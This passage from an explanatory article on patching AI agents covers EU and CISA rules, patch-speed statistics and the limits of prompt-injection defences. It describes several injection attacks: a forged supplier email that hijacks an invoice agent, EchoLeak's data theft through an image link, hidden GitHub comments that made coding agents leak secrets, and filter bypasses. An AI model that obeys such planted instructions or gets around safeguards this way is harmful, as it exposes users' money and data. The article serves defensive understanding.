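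A flaw in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, shows why these repairs go wrong. An attacker could get the model to write a database query containing an "attach" command, which created files on the computer. The repair program blocked queries with dangerous words in them, including harmless queries that contained "attach", such as one about email attachments. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database itself to block the dangerous action, however the query was worded.

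Ma and colleagues found that many of the failed patches kept the software working but left it open to attack, while a smaller number stopped the attack but broke something useful. The developers' own patches changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for ordinary flaws. Those patches had to limit what the surrounding software would do with the model's output, rather than change the model so that it stops producing dangerous output.

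### What EU law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Mayoral-Vilches, of the security firm Alias Robotics, explains that the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack, so manufacturers generally don't have to report a newly discovered flaw that no attacker has exploited.

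The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It submits the reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Suppose the invoice agent's developer learned on 30 September that criminals were exploiting the missing check. The developer would have to send the warning by 1 October and the fuller notice by 3 October, but the reporting rule sets no deadline for the patch. The Act's duty to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" applies from 11 December 2027, and it doesn't give a number of days either.

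The Act covers products with digital elements on the EU market, so it should apply to a self-hosted invoice agent that a company sells there. Whether it covers a hosted agent is less clear, because customers may be buying only a service. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw are also difficult. Mayoral-Vilches cites criticism that a law built around manufacturers fits open-source software poorly.

It is also unclear whether prompt injection counts under the Act. The Act's definition covers weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit and, unlike CISA's list, does not require a CVE number. That seems broad enough to include a model that follows planted instructions, but Mayoral-Vilches deliberately does not address the question.

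Even if it counts, the developer may never get the reliable evidence that triggers a report. A hijacked invoice agent makes its payment with its usual permissions, so the transfer looks like normal work. In the self-hosted version, the records are on the customer's computers. The developer would probably hear of an attack only if a customer noticed the missing money and worked out that a planted instruction was responsible.

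Mayoral-Vilches also criticises the requirements due in 2027 more broadly. A manufacturer will have to show that its product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, but must repeat the assessment only after a "substantial modification". AI can find a flaw a week later in a product that nobody has changed. Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous checking instead, in which Alias Robotics has a commercial interest because it works on AI-based defences. The problem still applies to agents, which also change more often than most products. If regulators don't treat a new connector as a substantial modification, an agent could gain access to a customer's bank account without another assessment.

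## How long users take to install a fix

In the invoice example, Company A installed the fix after two days and escaped the attack, while Company B took 13 days and lost its money. Company B was not unusually slow, though. The security firm Qualys scans its customers' computers for known flaws. Its figures in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) imply that about half of affected computers still have a known exploited vulnerability two weeks after CISA lists it.

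The results for whole organisations are worse. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). A full fix took a median of 43 days, up from 32, though this presumably counts only the flaws they finished fixing.

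Attackers also got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches whose starting point Verizon knew, up from 20%. AI probably had little to do with either change, since the data end in October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that this was before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws. Verizon blames the slower repairs on the growing number of flaws.

### Nine days or 43

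Qualys contributed more than a billion repair records to Verizon's study, yet it reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately and includes only those eventually closed in its median. Verizon's median instead measures how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on every affected machine.

Suppose a company finds the same flaw on ten machines and fixes them after 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 14, 20, 31 and 43 days. The median fix time is nine days, but the company needs 43 days to fix every machine. If the flaw is also on an eleventh machine, a forgotten server that nobody ever patches, the median is still nine days because it counts only fixed machines, but the company never finishes fixing the flaw.

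Leaving out the open instances matters less than counting machines instead of whole organisations. Organisations closed 91% of the instances in the latest year of Qualys' data, so including the other 9% would raise the median by only a few days.

A 91% success rate per machine is also compatible with Verizon's 26%. If each machine independently has a 91% chance of getting the fix, a company with 14 affected machines will fix all of them only 27% of the time, and an attacker may need only one that missed the update. This comparison is rough because real machines often miss updates in groups, for example when they all belong to one neglected office.

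### More flaws on more machines

Qualys divided its records into four years, each running from November to October. The percentages below are the shares of instances still open after CISA listed the flaw.

| Year ending in October | Instances | Open after 7 days | Open after 28 days | Open after 364 days | Median days from detection to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 62% | 45% | 18% | 11 |
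| 2023 | 120.8 million | 71% | 35% | 7% | 12 |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60% | 27% | 5% | 9 |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68% | 35% | 9% | 9 |

The share of vulnerability instances that organisations left open after 28 days fell each year up to 2024, then rose in 2025. Qualys attributes the rise to the number of instances, because the median time to fix those that were closed was no longer than in 2024. Organisations had nearly eight times as many instances in 2025 as in 2022, and the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million.

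The last 9% of instances, about 47 million, may stay open indefinitely. The open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, even though scanners have found these flaws and criminals have used them.

Fixing eight times as many instances can take less than eight times as much work, because a company can send one browser update to 5,000 laptops with little more effort than to 500. The number of different flaws is a better guide to how many decisions people have to make. According to CyberScoop, the median organisation in Verizon's study had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. That is a 45% increase, compared with 78% for the number of instances in Qualys' data.

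Some of the growth may also come from Qualys scanning more machines. Qualys lists broader coverage of organisations as one cause of the rising volume in its main text. In an appendix, however, it says the number of organisations grew only modestly and attributes the backlog mainly to more instances in each organisation.

### The supposed speed limit

Verizon suggested that these figures might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on the speed of any process that depends on human decisions and approvals. Abbasi (2026), who leads threat research at Qualys, endorses the idea in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* and concludes that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells.

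Qualys' best evidence for a limit is that, in all four years, between 58% and 63% of instances were still open seven days after a scan detected them, despite three years of spending on better tools.

Other figures from Qualys make a natural limit doubtful. Organisations closed 61 million instances in 2022, the first year, and 480 million in the latest, so they can't have been working at full capacity in 2022. The share still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 27%, then rose to 35%. The mean time to closure fell from 79.5 days to 23.6, although part of that fall may be because recent instances have had less time to be closed very late.

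The type of machine matters much more than any general limit. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws and found that the median time to close a flaw was under 14 days on laptops and other user devices, where automatic patching is common. For a flaw in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco network devices, the median was 232 days. The first-week figure may be steady because the mix of quickly and slowly patched machines is steady. Qualys applies the limit only to manual patching, but its records combine manual and automatic patching, so the limit can't be measured separately.

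Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) says that most high-risk instances are on less important user devices suited to automated patching. If so, many organisations could do much better in the first week with existing tools. That supports Qualys' advice to automate but weakens the comparison with a law of physics.

Qualys also reports that organisations were slower than attackers for 88% of the 52 flaws. Attackers had exploited 29 of them by the day of disclosure, so faster patching could not have prevented the first attacks on those. Organisations were faster than attackers for about six of the other 23.

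Even that result makes defenders look worse than they were, because Qualys compares the average time to close a flaw with the first attack anywhere in the world. Late repairs also inflate that average. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a Java framework, the median repair time was 49 days but the mean was 266. Still, some organisations had plenty of time to fix a flaw before the first attack and didn't. Attackers first used a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software 71 days after its disclosure, but the median repair took 125 days.

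### Why people wait

Many delays are deliberate. An organisation may test an update before installing it, or wait for a scheduled period when the system can be offline, because restarting a server can stop a whole business. Other delays happen because nobody knows the machine exists, or because it's unclear who should update it. Qualys' examples include forgotten servers and software that staff installed without telling the IT department.

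An agent gives users more to test before they install a fix. Before moving to version 3.1, Company B might want to check that the agent can still read its suppliers' invoices and connect to the bank. The model may not respond the same way each time, so one successful payment is weak evidence that the next will work.

Installing an update everywhere at once can also do widespread damage. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to the detection rules in its Falcon software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Customers could choose to stay on an older version of Falcon, but those who did still received new detection rules.

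The CrowdStrike update was not a security patch, but a faulty patch sent to every machine could cause the same kind of failure. The usual precaution is to start with a few machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of those computers first and waited for crash reports, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A company with several invoice agents could update one, watch it handle a day's invoices and then update the rest. In the October example, the other agents would have been updated a day later, but still before the attack.

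### What automatic updates achieve

With automatic updates, nobody has to read a warning and decide what to do before a fix is installed. Qualys found that the median time to patch user devices was under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million instances. Comparing user devices with servers exaggerates the benefit of automatic updates, because laptops are also easier to restart and less likely to run a critical business process.

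Automatic updates may also explain some of the early repairs that Qualys attributes to organisations predicting which flaws attackers would use. In the year to October 2025, organisations closed 63.7 million instances, or 12% of the total, before CISA had listed the flaws. A laptop that installs every update would also close those flaws early, without any prediction. That is useful for a small company, which is unlikely to have staff who follow attackers' plans.

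An automatic update can still arrive too late. The developer may release it to users in stages, and a running program may keep using the old code until it restarts, which is a particular problem for an agent that runs for days without restarting. Users must also trust the developer's release process, because a criminal who gets malicious code into a release can reach every user who installs it.

### Agents that users must update themselves

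In September 2025, the developers of Flowise, an open-source program for building AI agents, released version 3.0.6 to fix a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw, in the part of Flowise that connects agents to MCP servers, let an attacker run code on the Flowise server. *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise* (Münch, 2026) reports that researchers confirmed attacks in April 2026, about seven months after the fix, when between 12,000 and 15,000 publicly reachable servers were still running unpatched versions.

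That count may be too high, because some of those servers may have had the fix. Internet scans can find a Flowise server more easily than they can identify its exact version. The seven-month gap between the fix and the confirmed attacks is more certain, and it was long enough for users on even a very slow update schedule to install the fix.

Münch, a co-founder of the security firm Mondoo, argues that many people who install agent software do not consider themselves responsible for its security. Someone builds a prototype in Flowise, colleagues start relying on it, and it never appears on the IT department's list of systems to update. One agent may also combine a model, a framework and several MCP servers from different developers, with no single place to look for security warnings.

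Mondoo sells help with patching, but independent facts support part of its argument. An attacker did not need an AI-specific technique to exploit Flowise, and an ordinary update would have closed the flaw. Other kinds of software also go unpatched. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (Tenable, 2026), published by a security firm that contributes data to Verizon, found that development tools had the largest share of machines with unfixed known exploited vulnerabilities, and that the share was above 50% for nearly every type of product. Software for building agents resembles development tools, since technical staff often install it themselves to try something out.

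OpenClaw reached people with even less experience of maintaining servers. Li and colleagues describe how users without programming knowledge could install it and give it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram. The project had no security response team while it was growing fastest. It had more than 360,000 GitHub stars by late April 2026, but that is a poor guide to how many vulnerable copies are running, because people can star a project without installing it.

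Monthly updates look much worse for OpenClaw than for most software because it has so many fixes. It had 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or more than 180 a month. If each fix had come out with its advisory, a user who updated monthly would have been missing more than 180 fixes just before each update. Attackers will probably never use most of those flaws, but installing every new version is more realistic than reading six advisories a day to find the flaws they might use.

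Frequent releases make that advice harder to follow. CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that the security firm Backslash Security searched Claude Code's update logs and found more than 30 security-related fixes that Anthropic had made between April and early June 2026 without publicising them. One flaw let a command that could erase a whole codebase get past a safeguard if it contained an extra backslash. Another leaked users' login credentials, and a third let an agent plant a backdoor in the files that a computer's command line loads at startup.

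Users with automatic updates received the fixes without doing anything. But new versions can be slow or unstable at first, and software developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading. Claude Code had 16 releases in the first half of June, so a team that stayed a week behind was missing about seven. Some companies also upgrade later because they have to approve each version, keep long sessions running or work on networks with no internet connection.

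Anthropic did not announce the fixes, so a team that waited to update could not easily tell which ones it was missing. Backslash does credit Anthropic with patching quickly and says the company fixed every problem Backslash described.

Developers could make the choice easier by adding each security fix to an older version that has proved stable. A cautious customer would then get the fix without a week's worth of new features. PHP's developers did this in October 2026, when they fixed several versions at once. However, the developer has to test the fix separately in every version, and a small agent project may not have the capacity to do that.

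### Hosted agents and their servers

Customers of a hosted agent do not have to install fixes, and forgotten copies are much less of a problem because the developer knows which servers the agent runs on.

The disadvantage of having the developer install updates is that customers can't hold back a bad one. If version 3.1 rejected genuine invoices, every customer's payments could stop on the same morning, much as CrowdStrike's rules failed everywhere at once. The developer can limit the damage by updating a few customers first, but the others then stay exposed to attack for a little longer.

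Hosting works best for flaws in the agent's own code. The developer also depends on operating systems, network equipment and other companies' software, and has to install their fixes on servers that customers use all day. Qualys found that organisations patch these machines most slowly. A hosted agent may also use a connector on the customer's own network, and the customer must update that connector.

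### The US government's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to install the most urgent fixes within three days. The order, *BOD 26-04* (2026), cites AI as one reason, because attackers who use it may leave defenders less time after a patch is released. It replaces a 2021 directive that usually gave agencies two weeks to fix each recent flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

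The new deadline depends on four questions. Is the affected system exposed to the public internet? Is the flaw on CISA's list? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which reduce to these rules:

| Conditions that apply | Deadline |
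|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Any two, except the pair below | 14 days |
| Only automated attack and total control | 60 days |
| Only a place on CISA's list | 14 days |
| Only public exposure, or only automated attack | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | Next major upgrade |

If a flaw with a three-day deadline is on CISA's list and gives an attacker total control, the agency patching it must also check whether someone has already broken in, because the patch would not remove an intruder.

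Few fixes should have a three-day deadline. In a trial at one large agency, CISA found that 1% of instances did and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). An agency may also get a longer deadline for a flaw by taking the affected system off the public internet.

A three-day deadline is still very short. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that weekends and holidays count toward it, and that most mature companies allow themselves longer. The order also covers cloud services, so an agency that uses a hosted agent is responsible for a deadline that only the agent's developer can meet. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and adds that the guidance does not cover flaws that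 have no patch.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so there is no record of compliance yet. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. Private organisations are far from meeting the new deadlines. In the latest year of Qualys' data, 60% of instances were still open a week after detection, although most of those would probably not have had a three-day deadline.

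The rules fit some agent flaws well. The Flowise flaw gave an attacker control of servers on the public internet. If CISA also judged that an attack could be automated, agencies would have three days to install the fix, even if the flaw was not yet on CISA's list. The PraisonAI flaw, which a scanner found in under four hours, would probably have had a 14-day deadline, because it let strangers start agents but not take full control.

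It is harder to say whether the invoice agent is publicly exposed. Tenable describes an exposed system as one that outsiders can reach at its own internet address, which would exclude an agent on an office network. CERT/CC defines exposure more broadly, as access by untrusted people over public networks, which could include the agent because anyone can email it.

Suppose attackers can exploit the flaw automatically, it gives them only partial control, and it is not yet on CISA's list. An agency would have until 19 December under the narrow definition and 3 November under the broad one, counting from the fix on 20 October. Company B updated on 2 November, so it would have met either deadline, but it had already lost its money on 24 October.

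## Whether flaws in the AI model itself can be patched

Deadlines like CISA's depend on there being a fix to install. For the invoice agent, that fix was version 3.1, which added the missing check of the account number. Suppose a criminal emails the updated agent to say that a supplier has changed banks and that the owner has approved the new account. The agent updates the supplier's record. When the false invoice arrives, its account number matches the record, so the check lets the payment through. The check works as intended, but the model had already accepted a stranger's claim, and no single line of code caused that mistake.

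This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the agent but writes something the agent will read. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection is the bigger danger for an agent that reads strangers' email.

### Why there is no line to correct

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the query, so it can't run as a command.

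David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from all the text it has received, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. A developer can label an email as untrusted, but the label is just more text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

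Even a perfect separation would not help the invoice agent much, because its job is to act on what it reads. A genuine invoice includes a request for payment within 14 days, to a certain account, with a certain reference. The owner wants the agent to follow that request but ignore a claim about approval in the next sentence. To do that, the model has to judge who is entitled to decide what, and it will sometimes be wrong.

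OpenAI takes a similar view of the agent in its Atlas web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI expects to work on the problem for years.

David C advises against using a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, while OpenAI hopes to reduce the risk until people can trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Both wrote in December 2025, and models have become much harder to hijack since then. The choice between these views depends partly on how low the success rate of attacks can go.

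Lists of vulnerabilities are little help in measuring the problem. Ma and colleagues searched 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI software to find their 41 flaws involving a model's output. About half of the 41 were rated critical, and in 20 of them the surrounding software ran code or expressions that the model had written. If a false email misleads a model, there may be no comparable software flaw to list.

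### Rewriting the instructions

The fastest way for developers to respond to an injection is to change the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The developer of a hosted agent can apply the change to every new conversation within minutes, but a self-hosted agent usually gets it with the next update.

Anthropic has used this method as a quick repair for another kind of problem, weaknesses in child safety that appeared in tests of its Mythos 5 model. It largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt of its Claude app, and left further training to later models. This change protects only users of the app. A company that builds its own agent on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it has to make the change itself.

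The invoice agent's developer could add a rule that the agent must never change bank details because of an email. This would probably stop the simplest attacks, but it would also block updates from genuine suppliers who have changed banks. An attacker could then put the new details in an attachment, or describe the change as correcting a typing error. The rule makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out, because the model's output also depends on everything else it has read.

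Developers can also mark which text came from outside. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting. David C says such marking can make injection harder, but considers it another attempt to impose a distinction the model lacks.

### Filters trained on a few examples

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks text before the main model reads it or the main model's output before it takes effect. Developers can update a filter without changing the main model, so they can respond to a new attack quickly.

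In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how well this works against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. They did not test it against prompt injection. They took one example of each jailbreak method, had a language model write many variations, and trained a filter on them. Their best filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold for attacks that differed from the examples. A 30% success rate, for example, would fall to about 0.1% and 2%, respectively.

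This result is encouraging for a defence that needs only one example, but someone has to notice that example first. An AI company can often inspect the conversation in which a jailbreak occurs, but the developer of a self-hosted agent may never hear of an injection against it. The main tests also used fixed sets of attacks, so no attacker could study the new filter and try again.

David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes how an attacker can also get past an AI filter, by hiding an instruction in a puzzle that the main model can solve and the smaller filter can't. A filter as capable as the main model would close that gap, but every request would then take longer and cost more.

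Filters also stop legitimate work. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of which contain an injection, and its filter catches 95% of attacks while wrongly stopping 1% of genuine messages. The filter would stop nine or ten attacks and about 100 genuine emails. An employee who reviews the stopped messages would find that more than nine in ten are harmless, and might start releasing them without reading them closely. Making the filter less strict would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

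### Training the model against attacks

Further training is slower, but it changes how the model itself responds. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would react, including its private reasoning. The attacking model can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks and releases the improved model.

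In one attack found this way, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Some attacks ran over tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on the class of attack it had found and gave it to all Atlas users.

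OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's instructions, which it can change sooner than it can retrain the model. It has not said how long it takes to get from finding an attack to releasing a retrained model, so its speed can't be compared with the 47 days that the invoice agent's developer needed for version 3.1.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar programme at Google, which continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini and uses the results to make the model more resistant. One of the paper's lessons is that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure.

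Later OpenAI figures suggest that training helps, though progress on indirect attacks is slower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. Two months later, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the two tests are comparable, the failure rate fell by about four fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter, to 2.87%, for indirect ones.

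Training can also make a model too suspicious, so that it ignores a genuine request in an email or asks for confirmation too often. It may change unrelated behaviour too, so a company that has tested its invoice agent with one model has reason to test again before switching to a new one. Until it switches, it keeps using the less resistant model. Someone who runs an open-weight model gets no improvement until they download a new one.

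### Removing a tool or a permission

While the other repairs try to make the model less likely to obey an attacker, the developer can instead limit what happens when it does. If the invoice agent has no tool for changing bank details, no email can make it change them. The developer can add such a limit as quickly as any other software update, and the owner can often do it sooner through a setting. For Atlas, OpenAI recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites whenever the task allows, and giving it a specific job rather than telling it to "take whatever action is needed".

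If developers remove the agent's tool for entering new bank details, an employee must enter them by hand. Removing the tool protects only against attacks that need it. An attacker must then look for harm that the remaining tools allow, such as forwarding confidential invoices. Developers can also design the whole agent to limit what a hijacked model can reach.

New system prompts, filters and further training are stopgaps rather than patches, because the model can still obey a planted instruction. Removing a tool is closer to a patch because it completely closes one route of attack, but the model remains just as easy to deceive.

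### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence that blocks nearly every attack on a fixed list can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, filters and further training. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

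The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time.

Researchers can try thousands of versions of an attack and see exactly how each one fails, but a criminal who emails an invoice agent learns only whether money arrives. David C suggests taking advantage of this by logging the agent's failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

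But a criminal can practise elsewhere. Anyone who can get a copy of a self-hosted agent can run it and send it false invoices until one works. The real victim then receives only that invoice, so the victim's logs contain no failed attempts to notice. With a hosted agent, the criminal could open an account and practise there, but the developer would at least have a chance to spot the unusual activity.

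These studies tested older models, so their attack success rates should not be read as estimates for current ones. They still show that a low rate in a test means much more if the attackers knew about the defence and had time to work on it.

### Success rates for current models

*FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor, tests recent models on realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It plants attacks in these tasks, modelled on ones the firm's researchers have found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

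| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The differences between models are large enough to matter to anyone building an agent. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would cut the attack success rate by more than three quarters, in line with OpenAI's description of Astra as "significantly more robust". The ranking of the top models is less certain because their margins of error overlap, and the leaderboard has no result for GPT-6.2. PromptArmor also sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in finding attacks that work.

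The open-weight DeepSeek model did much worse than the leading American models at resisting hijacking. A company that runs its own model to keep invoices private may therefore be choosing one that is easier to hijack, and no provider will quickly improve it.

Anthropic's own tests give much lower rates for some of the same models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. PromptArmor's figure for Opus 5 is 10.0%.

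Chance explains little of that gap. Anthropic's zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% per scenario, but not with 10%. Even at a rate of 2.3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of no successes. The difference more likely comes from the tasks, the attacks and the protections around the model.

Those protections can matter more than the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time against the model alone and 0.5% of the time with Anthropic's safeguards on. A company that builds its own agent on the same model without equivalent safeguards could face a rate much closer to 31.5%.

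How well a model resists attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. An agent's owner can therefore learn little from a single rate for its model without knowing which tools, safeguards and attacks the test included.

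Attacks clearly succeed less often against newer models, though not on every test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. But the newer Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5 on PromptArmor's test.

### One attempt and many

A low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *s*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

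1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*s* = 1%) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (*n* = 100), the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The 1% rate is realistic. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic measured it against an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques, and that it represents "meaningful risk".

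| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing the success rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding. This is a real gain if each attempt takes money or effort, or risks detection. It helps much less against automated email, where making 1,000 attempts costs little more than making 100.

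Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can badly overstate the effect of repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, from which the formula predicts a success rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, the formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

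One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time against half of all agents and never against the other half. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen agent is only 43%. Repeating nearly the same text also does little to raise the chance of success, since a model that has rejected it once will probably reject it again.

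The attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from each failure, making the next one more likely to succeed. In that case, the formula understates the danger. However, a defender who notices the early failures can block the sender before the hundredth attempt.

Many customers may also run the same agent. If a criminal sends one email to 10,000 invoice agents, and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But nearly identical agents will tend to respond alike, so a given wording may work on thousands of them or almost none. The criminal can find a wording that works by practising on a private copy first.

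### EchoLeak, from report to fix

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Cross cites it as an example of an indirect injection that could steal data without any action by the user. The security firm Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the user later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents. The model followed the planted instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft restricted links and outside addresses to prevent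 this, but Aim Labs found ways around the restrictions.

Fortune reported that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more security issues in May. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. It gave the flaw a CVE number and rated it critical, and Aim Labs published its account on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence of attacks on customers.

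The repair took about four months, longer than the 90 days that researchers commonly allow before publishing and far longer than the 30 days that Anthropic and Project Zero are moving toward. Aim Labs kept the details from attackers by waiting to publish. If it had published after 90 days, customers would have had to restrict what Copilot could read or stop using it, because they could not have repaired it themselves.

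EchoLeak could be fixed because it depended on several steps, most of them in ordinary software. Microsoft could stop the attack by improving the filter, removing the link or preventing the browser from loading the image, even if the model still obeyed the email. These repairs do nothing against an attack that gets information out another way. In January 2026, according to The Next Web, an attack called Reprompt showed that injected instructions could take over whole user sessions in Microsoft's Copilot.

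### Bounties without CVE records

Microsoft issued a CVE record for EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability, but Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub issued none in three later prompt injection cases. The security researcher Aonan Guan attacked the three companies' AI agents that work inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects. The agents read titles and comments that outsiders can write. Guan planted instructions there and got each agent to reveal secrets such as access keys, according to The Next Web.

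| Agent | Where Guan put the instructions | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed code change | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | A discussion of an issue | Undisclosed |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | $500 |

The Copilot attack is particularly hard for a careful user to prevent because the comment was invisible on the page people see but present in the text the agent read. A developer could look over the issue, find nothing wrong and assign it to the agent.

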